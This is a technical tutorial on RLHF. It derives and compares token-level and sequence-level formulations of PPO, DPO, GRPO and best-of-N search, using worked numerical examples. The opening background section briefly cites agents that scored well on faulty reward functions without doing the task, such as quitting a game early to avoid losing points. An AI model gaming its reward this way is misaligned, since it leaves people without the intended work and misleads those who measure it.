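# Token-level and sequence-level formulations of RLHF and search-based alignment

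## Learning from preferences: the background

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a hand-written reward function. Good reward functions are hard to write. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what reward function would suit a household robot. They also list systems that scored well on a faulty reward function without doing the task, including agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Two groups independently introduced learning from comparisons in 2011 under the name preference-based reinforcement learning, and the name RLHF came later.

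Learning from preferences is best known for its use in training language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern at OpenAI with InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked model outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model to produce outputs that the second model scored highly, using 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. These preferences are mostly those of the labellers and researchers, and Ouyang and colleagues do not present them as human values in general.

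Training recipes have since gained more stages. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one stage among several, alongside reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Most of the definitions below also apply there, with the checker replacing the model of human preferences.

### How a language model assigns a probability to a response

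A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a prefix, which is the prompt plus any tokens generated so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the prefix, and the model runs again. This repeats until the procedure draws a special token that marks the end.

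Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_H)$ for the response, where $H$ is the number of tokens. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of the whole response as a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the model gives "Paris" probability 0.8, then a full stop 0.9, then the end marker 0.95. The three-token response has probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684. These products shrink quickly as responses get longer. A 200-token response has a probability below one in a billion even if each token has probability 0.9. Software therefore works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum over tokens.

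### Preference pairs and reward models

Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one, so RLHF usually uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that the labeller preferred, and a response $y_l$ that the labeller rejected. A ranking of several responses can be split into pairs. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs.

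To get from comparisons to numbers, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If one response scores 2 and the other 1, the model predicts that labellers will prefer the first about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, so comparisons can never fix the absolute level of the reward. One can add any amount that depends only on the prompt and every prediction stays the same.

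Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation. It gives every response a single score, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. The preferences of real groups of people do not always follow this rule.

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. The common design takes a language model and adds a small layer that reads the network's internal state at the last token and outputs one number for the prompt and response together. Training minimises

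$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the preference pairs. In the example above, this loss is about 0.31 if the labeller chose the response with score 2, and about 1.31 if the labeller chose the other one. Gradient descent on the loss pushes the two scores apart in the direction of the human choice.

### The KL-regularised objective

A reward model is only an estimate, and it is least reliable on text unlike its training data. Lambert reports an experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a preference dataset in two and fitted one reward model to each half. They trained a language model against the first reward model and tracked how the second scored it. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's score no longer carried over to the second's.

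The standard remedy is to penalise the trained model for departing from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions; here it is simply the language model.) The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the two models' probabilities over responses that the trained model writes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

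It is zero when the models agree and grows large when the trained model often writes things that the reference policy would almost never write. The KL-regularised objective is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model's outputs in the range where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

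This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This distribution multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to sum to one. For each prompt, the objective equals $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and this distribution, plus a term that does not involve $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so setting $\pi$ to this distribution maximizes the objective.

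Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards 2 and 1, and the reference policy writes them equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy writes the better response 73% of the time, and the objective is 1.62. Raising this to 90% would increase the average reward from 1.73 to 1.90, but the larger penalty would lower the objective to 1.53. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy writes the better response more than 99.99% of the time. For real text, training needs an algorithm because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute exactly.

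The penalty is less widely used than it was. Lambert notes that many developers switch it off when training models on reasoning problems with checkable answers.

### Bandits and Markov decision processes

In reinforcement learning, a contextual bandit is a problem in which the agent observes a context, takes one action, and receives a reward, after which the episode ends. For example, a waiter might recommend one dish to each guest. The guest is the context, the dish is the action, and the guest's enjoyment is the reward. The waiter never learns how much the guest would have enjoyed the other dishes, and the recommendation doesn't affect who sits down next.

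In a Markov decision process (MDP), actions have consequences for later choices. Lambert's example is a thermostat that tries to hold a room at 70°F:

- The **state** is the current temperature.
- The **action** is to turn the heater on or off.
- The **transition** is the rule by which the state and the action produce the next state: the room warms with the heater on and cools with it off.
- The **reward** is 1 at each step when the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise.
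- The **policy** is the rule for choosing actions, for instance "on below 70°F, otherwise off".

The number of decisions in an episode is its horizon. A contextual bandit is the special case with a horizon of one.

The value function $V(s)$ is the total reward that the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows its policy. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one degree with it off, and ten steps remain. Starting from 65°F, the room comes within range on the third step and stays there, so the value is 8. From 60°F, it comes within range only on the eighth step, so the value is 3. Neither state gives a reward itself, but 65°F has the higher value because it leads to more reward later. The advantage of an action is the expected total reward after taking that action minus the value of the state. It measures how much better the action is than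 what the policy does on average.

### PPO, DPO and best-of-N

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, although Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, first tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It alternates between two phases. In the first, the current policy acts (for a language model, it writes responses), the reward comes in, and a learned value function helps to estimate the advantage $\hat{A}_t$ of each action. In the second, several rounds of gradient ascent make actions with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. The policy changes during these rounds while the data stay the same, so PPO weights each action by the importance ratio $\rho_t$, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that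 sampled it. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops rewarding increases in a good action's probability once it is more than 1.2 times what it was at sampling, and stops rewarding decreases in a bad action's probability once it is below 0.8 times. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. A drawback for language models is that PPO in its usual form needs a policy, a reference policy, a reward model and a value function, each typically a large network.

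Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, dispenses with the separate reward model and with sampling during training. It runs the exact solution above backwards. If $\pi^*$ is optimal for some reward, then that reward must equal $\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The second term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, and with it goes the sum that nobody could compute. What remains, $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ for the model $\pi$ in training, is the implicit reward. Write it $\hat r(x,y)$. DPO trains it just as one would train a reward model, with the loss

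$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over preference pairs, except that the parameters it adjusts are those of the language model itself. At the start the two models are identical and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If, with $\beta = 0.1$, the log probability of the preferred response then rises by 2 and that of the rejected one falls by 3, the loss drops to 0.47. Only the gap counts, however, and in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected one faster. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO better than PPO at controlling sentiment and at least as good at summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert's reading of later comparisons is that reinforcement learning methods come out slightly ahead, while DPO remains popular because it is so much simpler.

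Best-of-N does not change the model's parameters. The model writes $N$ complete responses to the same prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the user gets the response with the highest score. Every answer therefore requires $N$ generations. Best-of-N still changes the distribution of responses, so one can measure its KL divergence from the reference policy, as with a trained model. Lambert reports that this divergence is much smaller than PPO's.

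### Search, and the choice of unit

Best-of-N is a simple case of search, which here means proposing candidates, scoring them and selecting among them. One round of this is called a search step. Best-of-N has only one, and its candidates are finished responses. Other methods search while generating the text. They propose several continuations of a prefix, keep the promising ones and extend those further.

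None of these definitions specifies how large an action is or when a search step should take place. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which presents an open-source training framework, describes PPO training as a bandit environment, where the model receives a prompt, produces a response, and gets one reward that ends the episode. But the description also includes a KL penalty at each token, which suggests a token-level view. One can treat either the whole response or each token as one action, and a method that searches during writing can select after every token or only after a longer stretch, such as a sentence.

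## One action per response or one action per token

RLHF can treat a whole response as one action or each token as a separate action. A given model generates the same text either way, but the choice determines which quantities a training algorithm can define and estimate before the response is complete.

### The two definitions

| | Sequence-level formulation | Token-level formulation |
|---|---|---|
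| State | the prompt $x$ | the prefix $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$, starting from $s_1 = x$ |
| Action | a complete response $y$ | the next token $y_t$ |
| Transition | the episode ends | the token joins the prefix, giving $s_{t+1} = (x, y_{\le t})$; the episode ends after the end marker |
| Reward | $r(x,y)$ | $r(x,y)$ for the end marker, 0 for every other token |
| Horizon | 1 | $H$, the number of tokens |

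The right-hand column follows *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026). The transitions are deterministic, so a given prefix and token lead to only one next prefix. Because responses vary in length, Han and Hu add an absorbing state. The process enters this state after the end marker, never leaves it, and receives no further reward.

The sequence-level action space is far larger than the token-level one. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) writes it as $\mathcal{V}^L$, for a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ and a maximum length $L$. With 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of 200, there are $10^{1000}$ possible actions, compared with 100,000 at each step of the token-level formulation. However, the sequence-level formulation matches the form of preference data, since labellers compare complete responses to the same prompt.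 Kaufmann and colleagues point out that bandit researchers call such a comparison a duel.

### A two-token example

In a toy problem small enough to check by hand, the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and every response is two tokens long, so no end marker is needed. The reference policy picks each token with probability 1/2 at each step, and $\beta = 1$.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability |
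|---|---|---|---|
| AA | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 1/4 | 3/14 |
| AB | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 1/4 | 3/14 |
| BA | ln 7 ≈ 1.95 | 1/4 | 7/14 |
| BB | 0 | 1/4 | 1/14 |

The last column comes from the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, with $e^{r}$ equal to 3, 3, 7 and 1 for the four responses.

A model that writes one token at a time matches these probabilities by choosing A first with probability 3/7 and B first with probability 4/7. After A, it picks each token with probability 1/2. After B, it picks A with probability 7/8. The probability of BA is then 4/7 × 7/8 = 1/2, as in the table.

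### What the two formulations share

The chain rule converts any set of next-token probabilities into a distribution over responses, and any distribution over responses into next-token probabilities. The token-level and sequence-level formulations therefore allow the same set of policies.

The two formulations also assign the same value to each policy. Only one token in a response earns a reward, and that reward is $r(x,y)$, so the expected total over tokens equals the expected reward of the response. This equality requires a discount factor of 1. Much of reinforcement learning uses a lower factor, which shrinks rewards that arrive later. With a factor of 0.99, a reward at the 200th token would count for about 14% of the same reward at the first, and a good long answer could score lower than a mediocre short one. Lambert reports that virtually all RLHF implementations set the factor to 1,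 because the reward concerns the response as a whole.

The KL penalty splits in the same way. The log ratio for a response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Taking the average gives the identity that Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, state for sequences:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

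In the two-token example, the optimal policy has a divergence of 0.010 at the first token. At the second token, the divergence is 0 after A and 0.316 after B, and B comes first 4/7 of the time. The total is 0.010 + 4/7 × 0.316 = 0.191, and calculating it directly from the four response probabilities gives the same result. With the same rewards, policies and penalty, both formulations have the same optimal policy. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes this sum over tokens as the common way to estimate the sequence-level divergence in practice.

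The last equivalence concerns training. REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient algorithm: it samples responses, then adjusts the model's parameters to make each sampled action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. For whole responses, the gradient of the expected reward $J$ follows from the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

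The token-level version of REINFORCE multiplies $\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$ by the total reward from step $t$ onwards. All the reward arrives at the end, so that total is $r(x,y)$ at every step. By the chain rule, the token log-probabilities sum to $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, so the token-level and sequence-level versions compute the same gradient from every sample.

With a KL penalty in the reward, the two formulations agree only on average. The sequence-level version multiplies each token's term by the penalty for the whole response, while the token-level version leaves out the penalties on earlier tokens. Tang and Munos show that the omitted terms, almost half of the total, average to zero, so including them only adds noise. This assumes that the responses come from the current model. Responses from an older copy need a correction, and in that case the two formulations do differ.

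### What only the token-level formulation has

The token-level formulation has a state for each prefix of the response, while the sequence-level formulation has no states between the prompt and the finished response. The value of a prefix is the expected reward if the model finishes the response from there. Under the uniform reference policy in the example, the prefix A has value 1.10, the average of the rewards for AA and AB. The prefix B has value 0.97, and the empty prefix has value 1.04.

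Values allow credit to be assigned more precisely. Suppose the model samples BA, with reward 1.95. A sequence-level algorithm can subtract a baseline, an amount that does not depend on the sampled response, from the reward. Han and Hu explain that this does not bias the gradient because $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ averages to zero, so a constant multiple of it does too. With the average reward as the baseline, both tokens get credit of 1.95 − 1.04 = 0.91. A token-level algorithm that knows the prefix values can use each token's advantage instead. B lowered the expected reward from 1.04 to 0.97, an advantage of −0.06, and A raised it from 0.97 to 1.95, an advantage of 0.97. The advantages also sum to 0.91, but now A gets the credit and B gets a small penalty.

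Like a baseline for each prompt, a baseline for each prefix leaves the average gradient unchanged, because $\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$ averages to zero over the next token. A good baseline for each prefix can reduce the noise, but it requires estimating a value for each prefix.

The token-level formulation can also use dense rewards, which score individual tokens. One current use is distillation, which trains a model to imitate another. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) rewards each token with the log ratio of its probability under the target model to its probability under the model in training. A sequence-level algorithm could use such rewards only by adding them up. If a checker awards one point for a correct calculation at token 50 and deducts one for a mistake at token 150, the total is zero, the same as for a response with neither. With token-level rewards, REINFORCE would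 make tokens 51 to 150 less likely, because only the lost point counts toward their return.

### A reward for responses, optimised over tokens

RLHF with PPO usually mixes the two formulations. The reward model scores only complete responses, while PPO treats every token as an action and learns a value function over prefixes. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT this way and initialised the value function from the reward model.

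*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, computes a penalised reward $R(x,y)$ for a whole response. It takes the reward model's score and subtracts $\beta$ times the log ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference policy.

PPO spreads this over the tokens. Each token pays its own share of the penalty, and the end marker also collects the score from the reward model:

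$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } y_t \text{ is the end marker} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The token rewards add up to $R(x,y)$. In the example, suppose the model has reached the optimal policy and writes BA. The reward for the first token is −ln(8/7) = −0.13. The reward for the second is −ln(7/4) + ln 7 = 1.39, which includes ln 7 because this token completes the response. The total is 1.25, the same as for the other three responses, so shifting probability from one response to another would not increase the expected total.

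*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) calls this mixture an "interesting contradiction", because the reward belongs to a bandit while the optimisation works on tokens. (The paper writes the token reward slightly differently, with $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the reward and the rest of the penalty as a separate entropy bonus.) The objective is the same either way, so it contains no contradiction. The difficulty is that no labeller has judged a prefix, so the value function's estimate of how promising each prefix is has to be learned from whole-response scores.

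Some implementations add the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term for each token instead of including it in the reward. Lambert describes this as common for GRPO, a method explained below. Tang and Munos show that differentiating these terms one by one gives only part of the gradient, because it ignores how a token affects the penalties after it. In the example, starting with B leads to an expected penalty of 0.316 at the second token, and starting with A leads to none. The full gradient includes the effect of choosing B on this later penalty, but the token-by-token version does not. They also found that differentiating the sampled log ratio gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty only adds noise. In a small numerical experiment meant to reduce the divergence, the divergence increased over time.

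### Is the token-level formulation degenerate?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that the token-level formulation, as developers set it up, is really a contextual bandit. First, the state is only the prompt followed by the model's own past actions, so writing tokens builds up a response without moving through any environment. Second, the reward arrives at the end, and the algorithm divides it equally among the tokens. They conclude that reinforcement learning here reduces to a kind of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to raise the probability of chosen text.

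Their main target is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO has no value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a response gets this number as its advantage.

#### The state as a list of past actions

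When a model answers a single prompt, the prompt and the tokens so far determine the state, but knowing about intermediate states can still be useful. In a maze, the starting square and the moves so far also determine where the walker is, and it still helps to know that a corridor is a dead end. The token-level formulation differs from a maze in that two different prefixes never lead to the same state, so the states form a tree. What a model learns about one prefix can help with another only if the network generalises.

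In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) had already argued that deterministic transitions reduce the problem to a bandit, and they tested whether modelling prefixes helps. They compared REINFORCE on whole responses with a version that treats each token as an action and learns a baseline for each prefix. With GPT-4 judging outputs against reference answers, the win rates on summarisation were 70.7% for whole responses and 70.4% for tokens. On dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, they were 55.3% and 52.3%. PPO did worse, at 67.6% on summarisation and 32.0% on dialogue.

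The first two methods have the same average gradient, so they should in theory give similar results. In this comparison, the learned baselines brought no benefit. PPO differs in more ways. For example, it replaces part of the observed reward with its own value estimates. Ahmadian and colleagues found that putting more weight on these estimates lowered the final reward.

Poor value estimates may be the explanation. *VinePPO* (2024) reports that PPO's value network performs badly in language model training, and tests a replacement that values a prefix by sampling several continuations from the model and averaging their rewards. On several mathematical reasoning tasks, this did better than PPO and methods that don't assign credit to individual tokens. A pure bandit formulation has no equivalent, because it treats the whole response as a single action. The result is good evidence that prefix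 values carry useful information, at least for reasoning problems and when the estimates are accurate.

The premise also fails outright for models that act in several turns, for example by running code or searching the web, because the next state then depends on what the environment returns. *SeeUPO* (2026) calls a single-turn task a contextual bandit when the whole response is the action, but treats a multi-turn task as a standard MDP even when each action is a complete turn. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) makes the same distinction and adds that an agent may observe only part of the state. One cannot treat such an episode as a single action, because the model must see each result before writing what comes next.

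#### Equal credit for every token

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but the token-level formulation doesn't require this. PPO gives different tokens different advantages even when the whole reward comes at the end. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) likewise presents a theorem that uses only each response's total reward but can still model information about individual tokens.

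Equal credit within one response also does not imply that every token contributed equally. In the example, with the uniform policy and the average reward as the baseline, the first token gets credit of 0.91 when the model samples BA and −1.04 when it samples BB. The average is −0.06, which is exactly the advantage of starting with B. Equal sharing needs many samples to estimate this advantage well, while accurate prefix values would need fewer.

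The objection is stronger for response length. Standard GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 then receives a penalty of 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 per token if it has 1,000. Samineni and colleagues used GRPO to train models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Wrong answers grew much longer during training, while correct ones grew only slightly. The researchers argue that the length bias, more than any improvement in reasoning, explains why models trained this way write so much. However, developers can remove the division by length without changing the formulation. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that divides by a fixed constant instead.

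#### The reduction to supervised fine-tuning

Samineni and colleagues derive their conclusion by dropping the KL penalty and assuming that the importance ratios stay within the clipping range. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the GRPO gradient becomes a weighted sum that raises the log probability of correct responses and lowers that of wrong ones. When two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Their alternative, filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning, uses equal weights.

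The algebra is correct, but it proves less than the name suggests. The REINFORCE gradient above is already a log-probability gradient weighted by reward in both formulations. The proposed alternative also samples from the current model and trains against wrong answers, both of which are unusual in supervised fine-tuning but normal in reinforcement learning. It is hard to see how it differs from a policy-gradient method with rewards of +1 and −1.

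The two often perform similarly in their experiments. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 91.5% with the alternative, 92.1% with GRPO and 91.8% with PPO. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 65.9% with the alternative and 71.4% with GRPO. Training on correct answers alone brought that model to 53.6%, but for a model a third of the size, training on correct answers alone scored 44.0% and GRPO scored 37.7%.

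*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison between GRPO and a method closer to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which sampled answers once from the original model and trained on the correct ones. With the same training prompts, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 66.9% on held-out counting problems with the supervised method and 77.8% with GRPO. Three rounds of fresh sampling raised the supervised score to 70.1%. This was one synthetic task and one model, but it suggests that the gap is real and that fresh samples explain only part of it. Credit for individual tokens cannot explain the rest, because GRPO gave every token in a response the same advantage. A likelier explanation is that GRPO also learns from wrong answers, which the supervised method discards but a bandit algorithm can use just as well.

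## What a reward for the whole response says about each token

A reward for whole responses, together with the reference policy and $\beta$, determines a value for every prefix. The change in value from one prefix to the next is a natural measure of what the added token contributed. GRPO instead gives every token in a response the same credit.

### The soft Bellman equations

The soft value of a prefix, written $V^*(s)$, is the highest KL-regularised return any policy can obtain from that prefix onwards, where the return is the reward still to come minus $\beta$ times the remaining KL penalty. One computes it by working backwards from the end of the response.

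Suppose only one token remains. Choosing it is a bandit problem, so the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective applies. The maximum value of the objective is $\beta \log Z$, where $Z$ is the solution's normalising constant and equals the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy.

One token earlier, each choice leads to a prefix whose best return is now known. That return takes the place of the reward, and the same argument applies again. Repeating this back to the prompt gives the soft Bellman equations:

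$$Q^*(s_t, a) = r(s_t, a) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

$$V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)\, e^{Q^*(s_t, a)/\beta}$$

$$\pi^*(a \mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)\, e^{(Q^*(s_t, a) - V^*(s_t))/\beta}$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the prefix $s_t$ with token $a$ appended, and $V^*$ is zero once the response is complete. The Q-function $Q^*$ is the best return after a particular choice of next token. If the only reward comes at the end, substituting the equations into each other leaves

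$$e^{V^*(s)/\beta} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

where the average runs over the ways in which the reference policy might finish the response. Only rewards for complete responses appear on the right, so they fix the soft value of every prefix even though nobody has scored one.

In the two-token example, $\beta$ is 1 and $e^r$ equals 3, 3, 7 and 1 for AA, AB, BA and BB. The soft value after A is the logarithm of the average of 3 and 3, or ln 3 ≈ 1.10. After B it is the logarithm of the average of 7 and 1, or ln 4 ≈ 1.39. At the start it is the logarithm of the average of 3 and 4, or ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25. The optimal policy therefore chooses B first with probability 1/2 × 4/3.5 = 4/7, which matches the earlier calculation.

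Soft values can rank prefixes differently from ordinary values. Under the uniform reference policy, B had a lower value than A, 0.97 against 1.10, because that policy follows B with another B half the time. The optimal policy follows B with A seven times out of eight. Its expected reward after B is 1.70, and subtracting the penalty of 0.32 gives B a soft value of 1.39. The ranking also depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 10$, the penalty for departing from the reference policy is so large that the soft value of B falls to 1.02, below the 1.10 of A.

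### Every language model is optimal for some reward

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues use these equations to rederive DPO from the token-level formulation. They begin with a one-to-one correspondence between token-level reward functions and Q-functions. The backward recursion above computes Q-values from rewards, and a subtraction recovers the rewards: $r(s_t, a) = Q^*(s_t, a) - V^*(s_{t+1})$.

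Two different reward functions cannot share a Q-function. The proof works backwards from the end of a response to the last position where the two rewards differ. Everything after that position is the same under both, including the soft value of the next prefix, so the Q-values at that position must differ. The proof relies on the fact that a growing text never returns to an earlier prefix.

Any language model is therefore optimal for some token-level reward, with its logits (the scores it converts into probabilities) serving as Q-values. To interpret the logits this way, Rafailov and colleagues include $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the Q-function, which leaves the soft values unchanged. The result is fairly weak, since a model that writes gibberish is also optimal for some reward. A model's probabilities also don't identify a single reward, because adding the same number to every logit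 at one prefix leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the Q-values and the corresponding rewards.

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) derives the same correspondence from the chain rule of probability. An energy-based model scores complete responses and gives each a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The optimal policy of the KL-regularised objective has this form, with the score $r(x,y)/\beta + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. An autoregressive model, the usual kind of language model, scores only the next token. The paper shows that the two kinds of model can represent the same distributions, provided that each next-token score includes the soft value of the prefix that the token produces.

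Computing response scores from a next-token model takes time proportional to the vocabulary size times the length. Converting response scores into a next-token model takes far longer because it requires the same kind of sum as $Z(x)$, whose number of terms grows exponentially with length. RLHF training can therefore only approximate this conversion.

Blondel and colleagues also bound the error of the approximation. If no next-token score is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the KL divergence from the ideal distribution is at most $2T\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the maximum length. For 200 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound is 4, which is too loose to guarantee much. In their experiments with tiny synthetic languages, where exact sums are possible, both kinds of model converged to the same minimum loss.

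This is relevant to a dispute over whether next-token training makes models short-sighted. Blondel and colleagues argue that it does not, because at the exact minimum of the training loss, each token's score already accounts for everything that may follow. They attribute failures of planning to the difficulty of reaching that minimum. They concede that a next-token model's task is demanding, since it must both evaluate the next token and estimate the value of all possible continuations from the prefix alone.

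### Deriving DPO from tokens

Taking the logarithm of the third Bellman equation and inserting the first gives the implicit reward of a single token:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

This is the token's advantage, measured in soft values. For the response BA, the first token has an implicit reward of ln 4 − ln 3.5 = ln(8/7) ≈ 0.13. The second has ln 7 − ln 4 = ln(7/4) ≈ 0.56, which is the reward of ln 7 minus the soft value of the prefix B.

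When one adds up the tokens of a response, each intermediate soft value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the reward and the starting value remain:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, y_t) - V^*(x)$$

For BA, both sides equal ln 7 − ln 3.5 = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The starting value $V^*(x)$ is $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the original derivation of DPO. It cancels as it did there, leaving the DPO loss with each response's log ratio written as a sum over tokens.

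The loss and its gradient are exactly those of ordinary DPO, so training is unchanged. The derivation adds a guarantee that if people's preferences depend on the sum of some token-level rewards, the ideal DPO solution is the optimal policy for those rewards, however they are spread over the tokens. The guarantee requires both responses to start from the same prompt and run to the end. If the responses were unfinished, the soft values of their last prefixes would not cancel.

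### Likelihood search as reward search

The same cancellation connects DPO to search. Consider a search for the continuation that maximizes the sum of its token rewards, $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ for each token, and the soft value of the prefix where the search stops. Rafailov and colleagues show that this sum equals $\beta$ times the log probability of the continuation under $\pi^*$, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The best continuation is therefore the most probable one under $\pi^*$, and the search needs no separate reward model or value function.

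The equivalence is with a reward that includes the reference policy, which can change which response a search picks. Suppose two responses have rewards 2 and 1, $\beta$ is 1, and the reference policy writes them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The optimal policy gives the better response a probability of only 23%, so a search by likelihood picks the worse one, while best-of-N with enough samples would pick the better one. The equivalence also assumes an optimal policy, which a trained model only approximates.

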